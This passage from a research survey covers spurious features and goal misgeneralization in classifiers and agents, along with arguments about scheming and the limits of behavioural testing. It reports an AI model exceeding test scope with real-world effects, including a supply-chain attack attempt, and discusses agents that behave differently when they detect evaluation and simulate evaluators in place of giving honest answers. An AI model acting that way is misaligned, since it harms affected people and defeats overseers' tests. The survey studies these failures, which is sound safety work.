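Two methods from 2022 build this comparison into training. Both train several predictors that fit the same labels but make different predictions on unlabelled inputs, and someone then chooses among the predictors.

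Lee and colleagues' method, Diversify and Disambiguate (DivDis), uses one network with several output layers, or *heads*. It minimizes

$$\sum_i L(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I(f_i, f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i R(f_i).$$

Here $L$ is a head's loss on the labelled data, and $I$ is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled data, which is zero when the predictions are statistically independent. The term $R$ keeps each head's mix of predicted labels close to an expected mix, so that a head can't become independent by always predicting the same label. Lee and colleagues aim for independence instead of maximum disagreement because a head that always gave the opposite answer would still use the same feature.

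To choose a head, they rank the unlabelled inputs by how much the heads' predictions differ, label the top few (usually 16), and keep the head that is most accurate on them. The table shows worst-group accuracy after training on fully confounded versions of three datasets. In this version of CelebA, the label is whether the mouth is slightly open and the spurious feature is lipstick.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
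|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.0% | 57.0% | 22.8% |
| JTT | 26.5% | 51.2% | 40.5% |
| Worst-group training | 47.1% | 59.3% | 39.8% |
| DivDis | 82.4% | 85.6% | 71.5% |

The other methods had no unlabelled data, so the comparison favours DivDis. Two independently trained networks with the same selection step are a fairer comparison, and they reached only 36.0% on Waterbirds. Using labels to select a candidate helps little if every candidate relies on the background.

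The gain was much smaller on the chest X-rays of collapsed lungs, where the drain is the spurious feature. For patients without a drain, a standard ranking score (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) rose from 0.717 to 0.737. Lee and colleagues also selected the unlabelled images so that half showed a drain, which requires knowing about the drain beforehand.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train separate models one after the other. Their method, D-BAT, trains the first model in the ordinary way. The second has to fit the same labels while minimizing an agreement penalty on each unlabelled input,

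$$A = -\log\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1) + p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big),$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two models' probabilities for labels 0 and 1. If both models give label 1 a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 1.71. If the second model gives it 0.1 instead, the penalty is 0.20.

The biographies show why this can work. If the first model uses gender, a second model that fits the training labels but disagrees with the first on female professors and male nurses must give the same answers as the profession rule. Pagliardini and colleagues prove this for two binary features when the unlabelled data contain only the combinations missing from training.

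On a fully confounded Colored MNIST, D-BAT raised accuracy from 12.3% to 90.2%. On the digit-and-vehicle images, it raised accuracy from 50.0% to 73.3% when the unlabelled images came from the test distribution, but only to 58.0% when they showed other objects, such as frogs and cats, in place of the cars and trucks. These figures are for the better of the two models, chosen by accuracy on labelled, shifted validation data in which the spurious feature was random.

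### When the candidates miss the intended rule

How well D-BAT and DivDis work depends heavily on the share of counterexamples in the unlabelled inputs. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) varied this share in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. D-BAT worked best when every input was a counterexample, since it pushes the second model to disagree with the first on all of them. DivDis worked best when half were, since it seeks independent predictions, which agree about half the time on a binary task. At other shares, accuracy fell by up to 30 points. Lee and colleagues happened to test DivDis at its best share, because their unlabelled Waterbirds images came from the validation set, where half are counterexamples. Someone with new unlabelled data usually doesn't know the share.

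Benoit and colleagues also tested D-BAT with a kind of role swap, keeping the training data fixed and changing only which of two spurious rules was always wrong on the unlabelled images. With one set of images, a simple fully connected network scored 89.2% and a ResNet-18, a standard image network, scored 56.7%. With the other set, the fully connected network scored 55.4% and the ResNet-18 scored 77.0%. So neither network is better in general.

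Training five candidate models instead of two did not improve D-BAT's best worst-group accuracy on fully confounded Waterbirds, which stayed at 57.1%. Benoit and colleagues prove that for $n$ unlabelled inputs there can be $2n-1$ rules that all fit the training data and score 50% or less, even though any two of them agree on at most half of those inputs. Diversity alone therefore doesn't guarantee that any candidate is right.

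The second model may also disagree without learning a new feature. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that if the unlabelled inputs are easy to tell apart from the training data, the model can give different answers on those inputs alone. This could happen if the new biographies came from a website with a different layout.

*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) uses the idea to detect unfamiliar inputs, not to choose between rules. All heads of a network learn the correct labels of clean remote-sensing images, and an extra loss term encourages them to make different predictions on blurred ones.

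### How many labels the choice takes

Once the right rule is among the candidates, choosing it is cheap. Suppose the candidates are the gender rule and the profession rule, and 10% of new labels are wrong at random. Someone labels five biographies on which the rules disagree and keeps the rule that matches the majority. This picks the wrong rule only if at least three of the five labels are wrong, which has probability

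$$\binom{5}{3}0.1^3\,0.9^2 + \binom{5}{4}0.1^4\,0.9 + 0.1^5 \approx 0.0086 .$$

Five labels give an error rate below 1%, compared with 2.8% for three and 10% for one. A handful of examples is therefore enough to choose between two rules that always disagree on the chosen inputs, while measuring a group's accuracy to within a few points takes hundreds.

The experiments support this. On the digit-and-vehicle images, DivDis found the better head with a single label when Lee and colleagues chose the input by how much the heads disagreed on it. When they chose inputs at random, 32 labels were enough. On fully confounded data, DivDis with 4 labels also beat two other methods that used 128 labels.

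Random labelling is expensive when counterexamples are rare. If they make up 5% of the new biographies, finding five takes about 100 labels on average. Lee and colleagues also give a general bound for randomly chosen inputs. To pick the best of $N$ heads with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to label

$$m = \frac{2(\log 2N - \log \delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

inputs, where $\Delta$ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the next best. For two heads and 99% confidence, this is 48 labels if $\Delta = 0.5$ and about 4,800 if $\Delta = 0.05$. The bound is cautious, but it shows how much depends on finding inputs that separate the candidates.

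A single model's uncertainty does not reliably identify those inputs. Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026) show in *Active Learning of Robust Models* that a classifier which relies on the background can be confidently wrong about a waterbird on land. Labeling only the inputs with the highest uncertainty would miss many of the most useful images. They instead average the uncertainty over each source of data, such as a region or camera, and label examples from the sources with the highest averages. This improved worst-group accuracy over standard ways of choosing what to label, but it needs metadata that at least roughly track the spurious correlation.

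The vote always produces a winner, even if both candidates are wrong. With 10% label noise, the right rule should match about 90% of the labels, so a narrow win is a reason to label more examples and look for another candidate.

### Editing only the suspected feature

The last check changes the suspected feature in an input, leaves everything else alone, and compares the model's predictions before and after. In a biography, this could mean replacing "she" with "he" throughout. For images, Mucsányi and colleagues suggest changing the background, or deleting or replacing the foreground object. Unlike ablation, editing the input doesn't require finding the feature inside the network.

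*UNMASK* automates the check for text. One language model rewrites an example to remove a cue while preserving the correct label, a program confirms that the cue is gone, and a second language model checks the label. The model under test is considered to use a cue if removing it significantly lowers the probability the model assigns to the label that usually goes with that cue. This step starts from examples that contain the cue, so it can work without counterexamples.

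The test confirmed that BERT, a language model, used nine of ten cues in MultiNLI and that RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger pretraining, used six. The presence of one cue multiplied the odds of its label by ten, but neither model used it. A strong correlation in the data therefore does not prove that a model relies on it.

The edits are imperfect. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label. According to the paper, an edit can't hold every other property of the text fixed, and removing several cues together can overstate the effect of each. A useful control is an irrelevant edit of similar size. Hesse and colleagues used a control like this when studying individual units in image networks. Pasting in random patches lowered one network's average activation only from 2.98 to 2.68, while patches chosen to suppress the units lowered it to 0.94.

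A repaired model should also respond when an edit changes the intended feature, because a classifier that predicts "professor" for everyone would pass any test that changes only gender. Edits should both add and remove the spurious cue. After Hesse and colleagues' first repair, removing the patch from benign images lowered accuracy by 30 points, but adding the patch to malignant images lowered accuracy by 71.

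Editing can test only features that someone already suspects, and explanations of a model's predictions may not reveal others. Lee and colleagues could choose between two heads from heatmaps because one head focused on the digit and the other on the vehicle, and they knew which feature was intended. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was reliable enough to use. None of the three kinds of explanation they tested helped participants who hadn't been told about the possible spurious cues. Among those who had been told, only one kind helped, and only when the cue was visible.

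## Whether learning order and simplicity pick out an agent's intended goal

Unlike a classifier, which assigns labels, an *agent* takes a series of actions. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by giving it a numerical reward that depends on the results of its actions. If two goals earn the same reward throughout training, the reward doesn't determine which one the agent will pursue in other situations. An agent that learns a proxy goal can be as skilful as one that learns the intended goal, so its failures may not look like mistakes.

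### The coin and the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels with many different layouts, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10 and ended the level, and nothing else earned a reward. Getting the coin and getting to the end were therefore fully confounded.

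On test levels with the coin in a random place, the agents generally ignored it and went to the end. They still avoided enemies and obstacles, so they had kept their skills but had not learned the intended goal.

The share of coins an agent collects can hide whether it is pursuing them, because an agent that ignores the coin still runs into it fairly often. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The 3.6-point difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

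Langosco and colleagues' training method uses an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that estimates future reward. The two learned different proxies from the same reward, and neither proxy was the coin. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When the experimenters let the agent walk through the end wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor went through it and kept moving right all 114 times.

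Langosco and colleagues distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill by testing whether an agent's path is better explained by the pursuit of some goal or by an arbitrary rule. In a small grid world, they measured how improbable the path was under each explanation, with lower scores meaning a better fit. When an agent went to the place where its goal used to be, the goal explanation scored 14.1 and the arbitrary rule scored 30. When an agent got stuck after they moved its starting point, the goal explanation scored 72 and the arbitrary rule scored 69, so the goal explanation no longer fitted better.

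If the agent does have a goal, the probability that it is $R$, given the path $\tau$, is

$$P(R \mid \tau) \propto P(\tau \mid R)\,P(R).$$

In CoinRun's training levels, the paths are about equally probable under either goal, so the inferred goal depends on the prior $P(R)$. One could use a simplicity prior, but Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define.

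### When training cannot separate two goals

The theorem that pooled data cannot identify a classifier's intended feature has a close counterpart for agents. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, write the intended goal as a utility function $U$, which scores outcomes, and an alternative goal as $\tilde U$. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and $S$ is the set of conditions available for training. The training environment has *goal-environment ambiguity* between the two goals if they have the same optimal policies under every training condition:

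$$\arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}^\pi_\sigma[U] = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}^\pi_\sigma[\tilde U] \quad \text{for all } \sigma \in S.$$

Friedl and colleagues make two further assumptions in Lemma 1. The first is that under some condition outside $S$, every policy that is best for $\tilde U$ is very bad for $U$. The second is that the training method may produce any agent that acts optimally for $U$ throughout $S$. They conclude that training may then produce an agent that pursues $\tilde U$ under new conditions.

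The proof uses an agent that acts optimally for $\tilde U$ everywhere. Because of ambiguity, this agent is also optimal for $U$ throughout $S$, so training may produce it. Outside $S$, it competently does something very bad by the standard of $U$. In CoinRun, this is the agent that always heads for the end of the level.

Friedl and colleagues apply the lemma to honesty. They count an answer as honest if the agent believes it is the most probable one. During training, an evaluator rewards each answer that matches the evaluator's own best guess. An *evaluation simulator* is an agent that gives whatever answer it expects the evaluator to believe.

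Suppose developers train an agent to say whether code is correct, and a human engineer judges its answers. If the engineer makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that earns the maximum reward is an evaluation simulator. The training data contain counterexamples, because the engineer's opinion sometimes differs from the truth, but the reward on those examples favours the wrong goal.

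Suppose the engineer judges every training example correctly but would miss subtle bugs in harder code. Honest answers and simulated evaluations then earn the same reward in training but differ on the harder code. Friedl and colleagues prove that, even with this perfect training feedback, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

This second result depends on the training method being *indifferent* between equally capable agents. They define a method as indifferent between two agents if it might produce either "for all the developers know". The result is therefore about what developers can rule out, and it doesn't give the probability of producing either agent. Training might nearly always produce the honest agent without the developers being able to know it.

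An assumption about learning order or simplicity, such as that training favours the simpler goal, could let developers stop treating the two agents as equally possible. That example would help only if the simpler goal were also the intended one.

### Goals learned early and late

Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent may learn a proxy before the intended goal because the proxy uses simpler features or because it is *denser*, meaning that the agent achieves it more often and so gets more frequent feedback. In their Keys and Chests game, an agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only opening a chest earns a reward. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, even though half the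 keys were useless.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested more directly how the order of training affects an agent's goals. Their agents moved through mazes to reach an object with a particular colour (black, red or blue) and shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring). Brown and Young first trained 12 agents on one object each. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on a different one of the eight red and black objects, which added 96 agents for a total of 108.

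For the test, they put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. The objects included a new colour and two new shapes, and each agent had 100 attempts at each of the 276 pairs. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object predicted which one an agent would favour in about 90% of the pairs held out from the scoring.

Shape usually affected the choice more than colour, with crosses having the strongest effect. Black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. But whether shape or colour mattered more depended on the particular features. An agent trained on a red cross mostly went for crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mostly went for red objects. Colour and shape were fully confounded for both agents.

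Preferences from the first stage of training usually lasted through the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature, and the agent learned a weaker preference for the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to favour red more, but favoured crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

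Brown and Young explain these effects with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises the values of its features until their sum reaches a fixed target. In the simplest version, all features are equally easy to learn. If $\phi$ marks the features of the current goal and $w_0$ holds the values before this stage, the new values are

$$w = w_0 + \frac{\text{target} - \phi \cdot w_0}{\lVert \phi \rVert^2}\,\phi .$$

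With a target of 1 and all values starting at zero, this gives:

| Training | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Blue cross, then red cross | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |

After training on the red diamond, the red cross already has a value of 0.5, so the second stage adds only another 0.5, split between red and cross. If the goals share no feature, the second stage starts from zero for its own features and the order makes no difference. Brown and Young likewise found strong order effects only when the two goals shared a feature.

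Suppose the designers want an agent that goes for crosses, so red is a spurious feature. The second and last rows of the table end with the same confounded training on a red cross. The agent would choose a red ring over a green cross in the second row, where the spurious feature came first, but would choose the green cross in the last row, where the intended feature came first.

So a goal learned first can have a lasting advantage whether or not it is the intended one. A repair that treated whatever the agent learned first as spurious would train the last agent not to go for crosses. LfF failed in a similar way on digits when colour was the intended feature. Training on the intended goal before the confounded stage looks more promising, but it requires an early stage in which the spurious feature doesn't earn the reward. That stage can also teach the agent another preference, as it does for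 blue in the last row.

The advantage may be modest. Brown and Young fitted several versions of their model to 298 agents, including some trained with unrewarded objects in the maze. The version that accounts for order had a prediction error of 0.151, compared with 0.153 for one that ignores it. Considering only the last stage raised the error to 0.204, and predicting every outcome with equal probability raised it to 0.368. The goals an agent has trained on therefore matter a good deal, but their order explains only a small part of its preferences.

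The experiment also set the order in which agents learned the goals, by using a separate stage for each goal. It did not measure which of two confounded goals an agent learns first within a single stage, and the methods for classifiers rely on that within-stage order. Each agent had one training run with at most two stages, and all the agents used the same kind of network, so the sizes of the effects could be quite different for other agents.

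### How rare counterexamples can be

Agents sometimes need only a few counterexamples to learn the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues found that CoinRun agents did much better when the coin was in a random place in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere in it. But in a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, agents kept using the location as a proxy for the cheese until Langosco and colleagues spread the cheese over quite a large region.

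Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied training with much rarer counterexamples. They call a level *distinguishing* if a policy that is optimal for the proxy can score poorly there on the intended goal. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of training levels are distinguishing, and training stops at a policy whose average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. They prove that if $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, that policy may pursue the proxy.

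For example, if one level in 1,000 is distinguishing, a policy that gets full reward everywhere else and nothing there averages 0.999. Training with a tolerance of 0.01 could stop at this policy.

Their remedy is to train on the levels with the most *regret*. The regret of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$ is the difference between the best possible expected reward $V$ and the reward that the policy gets:

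$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

An algorithm called the adversary looks for levels where the agent has high regret, and the agent trains on those. Ideally, this produces a policy whose highest regret on any level is as low as possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of this ideal is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward on any mix of levels it later meets. Because the agent can see which level it is in, some policy has no regret on any level, so a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the ideal has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every level.

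Like JTT, this method upweights counterexamples. But it selects them by the current policy's regret instead of an early model's errors, so it doesn't assume that the agent learns the proxy first. Regret also identifies counterexamples better than low reward does. In a maze with no route to the cheese, every policy gets zero reward but also has zero regret, so an adversary that measures regret correctly won't favor that maze.

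The theorem assumes that the agent can train on distinguishing levels and that the reward is reliable on those levels. Fully confounded training violates the first assumption, and Friedl and colleagues' mistaken evaluator violates the second.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the method on three maze games, with distinguishing levels making up 0%, 0.001% to 10%, or 100% of the training levels. The cheese was usually in the top left corner in one game and on a dish in another, and the third game was a version of Keys and Chests. Ordinary training, which samples levels at random, produced misgeneralizing agents until distinguishing levels reached about 10% in the corner and key games, and about 1% in the dish game. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

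They compared two adversaries. One could only replay high-regret levels it had already sampled, while the other could also edit levels to make similar ones. They paired each adversary with two estimates of the best possible reward. The realistic estimate was the best reward the agent had ever achieved on the level, and the idealized one was the exact value, computed by an algorithm that solved the maze.

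The adversaries chose distinguishing levels more often than they occurred in the training data, except when they used the realistic estimate in Keys and Chests. All four combinations worked in the corner game when 1% of the levels were distinguishing. The editing adversary with exact answers worked in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, even one in 100,000.

With the realistic estimate, however, the editing adversary did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. Chests are scarce in that game's distinguishing levels, so the agent rarely achieved a high reward there by chance. The best recorded reward was therefore too low, which made the estimated regret small. The adversary can't detect that the agent is pursuing the wrong goal without evidence that a better result was possible.

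When there were no distinguishing levels, the method worked only if the edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner. Creating such counterexamples is easier in a simulator than with the biographies, because the programmed reward labels each new level automatically. But someone still has to build an editor that can change the right feature and write a reward that is still correct on the edited levels.

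### Arguments that training favours simple goals

Without counterexamples, developers might hope to predict an agent's goal from how simple the possible goals are. The best-known arguments of this kind are about *scheming*, in which an AI system performs well in training to gain power for a goal of its own. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether training is likely to produce such systems.

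One reason to think so is a *counting argument*, which *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) describes as inferring that a kind of outcome is likely because there are many more outcomes of that kind. Carlsmith cites a 2022 version by Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher. Suppose training rewards an agent for collecting gold coins. A non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to do well, such as getting gold coins or reward. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness, since any of these could give it a reason to perform well until it has more power. So among agents that get a high reward, there are many more schemers than non-schemers.

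The simplicity argument relies on the same variety of goals, because if almost any long-term goal will do, training can select a very simple one. Carlsmith distinguishes two reasons this might matter. A simpler goal might take up fewer of the network's parameters, leaving more for earning reward. Alternatively, training might select for simplicity for its own sake, even between agents with equal reward. Hubinger considers these two views of the same question, but Carlsmith is not convinced. He compares training to a buyer who mainly wants the cheapest house but also has other, poorly understood tastes. Carlsmith would predict the buyer's choice from the price.

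Carlsmith doubts that simplicity favours schemers overall. A schemer has to use computation to think about its training, work out that it should play along and check whether it is time to stop. He thinks this disadvantage generally outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal, although both may be too small to matter much. They might matter more early in training, when the network has less capacity to spare.

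He also doubts that counting the agents in a class shows how likely training is to produce one of them. If Bob's neighbourhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may still eat Mexican food because he prefers it. Similarly, training might favour one class of agents over another regardless of how many each contains.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, go further. They point out that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalize. Their example is a network trained to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, and the network trained on 992 problems. The number of functions that fit all the training problems is

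$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000 - 992},$$

and nearly all of them give wrong answers to most other problems. Yet networks trained this way do generalize. They also cite experiments in which researchers deliberately trained networks to do well on the training data and no better than chance on new data. Such networks exist, but ordinary training doesn't find them.

This is a strong objection to treating every function or goal as equally likely, but weaker evidence about which goal an agent will learn, because the new addition problems are the same kind as the training problems. CoinRun agents also generalize well to new layouts, but they go to the wrong place once the coin moves.

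Belrose and Pope also object to the simplicity argument. If "simple" means having a short description in a language that gives short descriptions to likely outcomes, then calling a goal simple just means that it is likely, which is no independent reason to expect it. If "simple" has its everyday meaning, nothing guarantees that training favours simple goals. They think what is known about networks' actual biases counts against scheming, partly because networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually, and a schemer would have to change its behaviour abruptly in response to subtle cues. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at 0.1% or less.

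Some commenters on the essay defended a version of the counting argument that weights each goal by its simplicity. Under a simplicity prior, the odds between a class $A$ of schemers' goals and a class $B$ of other goals are

$$\frac{\sum_{g \in A} 2^{-L(g)}}{\sum_{g \in B} 2^{-L(g)}},$$

where $L(g)$ is the description length of goal $g$ in bits. This version does predict that networks generalize, since simple functions get most of the weight. In one of Carlsmith's examples, there are $2^{100}$ schemers' goals for every other goal. Singling out one of $2^{100}$ goals takes about 100 bits, and if that makes each of them 100 bits longer than the other goal, the two classes have equal weight. The large number of goals then gives schemers no advantage.

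This leaves the length of the part that all the schemers share, roughly "pursue some long-term goal, and perform well in training as a means to it". One commenter argued that this part is short because the goal can be left to chance. But the arguments give no way to measure this length in the "language" of an actual network, or to compare it with the length of "get the coin".

A network may not store its goal separately from the rest of what it has learned. Carlsmith contrasts an agent with a "goal slot", whose contents could change without affecting its skills, with one that is a tangle of habits and patterns of attention. Belrose and Pope think that a goal is only a summary of behaviour and that separate goal slots would be an inefficient design. In the tangled case, a goal has no description length of its own, so only the whole policy can be simple or complicated. The CoinRun agent looks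 more like the tangled case, since its actor and critic did not share a proxy.

### Measuring whether a goal is simple

Some experiments have directly tested the idea that agents prefer simpler goals. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. A natural explanation is that colour is simpler than shape, because the agent observes colour directly but has to learn to recognize shapes.

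*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports training over 1,000 agents to check this. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the original game shrank its images so much that the line was invisible to the agent about half the time, and the gem about 20% of the time. So they built smaller mazes with clearly visible objects in pure colours and trained 100 agents that differed only in their *random seed*, the number that determines a network's starting weights and its training levels.

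Most of the agents still chose the yellow gem over the red line, but many chose the line when it was green. This is hard to explain if the agents simply prefer colour to shape, since neither line was yellow.

The likely explanation is that images store colour in separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both the red and the green one, so an agent can find a yellow line using either. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that agents that used the green channel preferred the green line, and those that used the red channel preferred the gem. With plain black backgrounds, the agents split about evenly between a red line and a green one. Which of these lines an agent preferred accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

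The choice of channel was arbitrary and could change with the seed. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was both skilful and strongly inclined to prefer a white gem to a yellow line. A description such as "colour is simpler than shape" would not have predicted any of this. Brown and Young's agents, which also learned from images of mazes, mostly generalized by shape.

A more useful definition is how readily a particular network learns to pursue a feature. Brown and Young's full model estimates this from the agents' choices. Its scores are 8.9 for crosses, 6.1 for rings and pluses, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black. Red falls between crosses and diamonds, which fits the finding that agents trained on a red cross mostly went for crosses and those trained on a red diamond mostly went for red. When Brown and Young fitted the model to three quarters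 of the training sequences, it predicted the rest almost as well as when they fitted it to all of them.

A measure of simplicity can therefore predict an agent's goals, at least for one kind of network in one kind of maze. But the scores come from tests that separate the features, such as a choice between a red ring and a blue cross, and so provide the kind of counterexamples that confounded training lacks. The scores can be reused to predict the preferences of similar agents, but scores for crosses and diamonds can't be used to predict how readily a network would learn to pursue something unrelated, such as paperclips.

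Honesty would be harder to measure in this way. To compare how readily an agent learns to give honest answers and answers that an evaluator would believe, experimenters would have to reward the truth in cases where the evaluator is wrong. They can do this by using a deliberately weak evaluator and questions whose answers they know. They would still have to assume that the result carries over to questions no human can judge, and the results for colour and shape suggest that even small changes to the task can reverse which feature an agent learns more readily.

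## Whether test scenarios and feature inspection pick out an agent's intended goal

Designers can watch what a trained agent does instead of predicting which goal it will learn. The counterpart of a balanced set is a collection of *conflict scenarios*, in which the intended goal and the proxy goal require different actions. For example, CoinRun levels with the coin in a random place were enough to show that the agents were heading for the end of the level.

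Conflict scenarios can identify the intended goal only if someone can say which act is right and the agent behaves in the test as it would in use. A classifier's balanced set has the same requirements, but they are usually easy to meet. Anyone who reads a male nurse's biography can record his profession, and the classifier has little information for distinguishing a test biography from a real one.

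### Saying which act is right

In a game, the programmed reward determines which action is right. For the code-checking agent that Friedl and colleagues describe, the conflict scenarios are programs with bugs that the engineer misses, so the engineer can't label them. Developers could plant known bugs, but they would have to assume that the agent treats planted bugs the same way as undiscovered ones.

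Sometimes the right act is obvious. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos 5 could break into computer systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and AISI had deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes one attempt at a supply-chain attack, which means compromising software that other people rely on.

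On a sealed network, an agent whose goal is to get the data within the rules may behave just like one whose goal is to get it by any means. AISI designed the test to measure skill, but the internet connection turned it into a conflict scenario. Nine of 43 is 21%, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

### When behaviour in a test fits two goals

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats testing as an identifiability problem. Let $\theta$ be a hypothesis about how the agent behaves in every possible situation. It determines a policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid h, z)$, the probability of action $a$ after the interaction $h$, given any sign $z$ that could help the agent tell a test from real use. An agent is *evaluation-aware* if its actions depend on such a sign. It doesn't need a concept of a test, because responding to a phrase that appears mostly in test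 instructions can be enough.

A test $E$ covers only a finite set of interactions, $\mathcal{H}_E$. Two hypotheses are *normatively indistinguishable* if they give the same probability to every possible set of results:

$$P_\theta(D) = P_{\theta'}(D) \quad \text{for all } D \in \mathcal{D}_E .$$

Theorem 1 applies when the tester observes behaviour only on $\mathcal{H}_E$ and an agent's policy may depend on $z$. Under the theorem, if two of the hypotheses have policies that match on $\mathcal{H}_E$ but differ elsewhere, no test confined to $\mathcal{H}_E$ can determine which of the two is true.

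In the proof, the probability of an interaction depends on which signs of a test the agent sees, what inputs the tester gives and how the agent responds. Only the responses depend on the hypothesis, and they have the same probabilities under $\theta$ and $\theta'$ throughout the test. The interaction is therefore equally likely under both hypotheses, however often the tester repeats the test.

The result depends mainly on the assumption that two such hypotheses exist. The proof would hold even for agents that never reacted to signs of a test. Evaluation awareness makes the assumption easier to satisfy, because the agent can then act differently in use than in the test, even on the same task. The result resembles goal-environment ambiguity, with the test in place of training, and has a similar limit, since it doesn't give the probability that training produces the bad agent. Santos-Grueiro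 presents it as a conditional result and notes that knowledge of how training shapes behaviour outside the test could rule out one of the hypotheses.

In a simulated example, agents cross a bridge over lava. The bridge always has visible guardrails during testing, but only half the time in deployment. One agent always avoids the lava. The other tries to take as few steps as possible and keeps to the safe path only when it sees guardrails. The table gives their failure rates over 100,000 runs in each setting.

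| Agent | In the test | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoids the lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes a shortcut without guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

An agent that needed guardrails to find its way could also pass the test and fail in use. The test therefore doesn't distinguish this lack of skill from a different goal.

Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to answer "refuse" when its instructions contained an evaluation notice and "comply" when they contained a deployment notice. It was right every time on new prompts with the same notices. With reworded notices, it was right in only 459 of 2,880 cases, and two thirds of its answers were not valid labels. It refused 458 times under the reworded evaluation notices and 501 times under the reworded deployment notices, so it no longer distinguished them. Varying the wording of a test may therefore expose a simple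 policy of switching behavior between evaluation and deployment. But because Santos-Grueiro trained the model to switch, the experiment shows only that such a policy is possible, not that ordinary training produces one.

### How much a test gives away

Testers can limit the problem by making tests resemble real use. Let $R$ record whether an interaction is a test or real use, with each equally likely, and let $Z$ be everything the agent observes. The agent can react to $R$ only through $Z$, and Santos-Grueiro derives the bound

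$$V \leq \sqrt{2\, I(Z; R)} .$$

Here $V$ is the largest difference between test and use in the probability of any set of actions. The mutual information $I(Z;R)$, measured with natural logarithms, is how much the observations reveal about $R$.

Suppose the observations amount to a sign that is right 55% of the time. Then $I$ is about 0.005, and the agent's rate of bad behaviour can be at most 10 percentage points higher in use than in the test. If the sign is right 90% of the time, the bound is 86 points. If it is always right, the bound exceeds 100 points, so it places no limit on the difference.

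Conflict scenarios are hard to disguise because developers deliberately make them more common in tests than in real use. If half of the test scenarios contain a conflict and only 1% of real interactions do, a conflict multiplies the odds that an interaction is a test by 50. For an agent in wide use, with perhaps 10,000 real interactions for every test, the odds would still be 200 to 1 in favour of real use. For an agent that developers haven't released yet, most conflict scenarios are tests.

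### What evaluation awareness undermines

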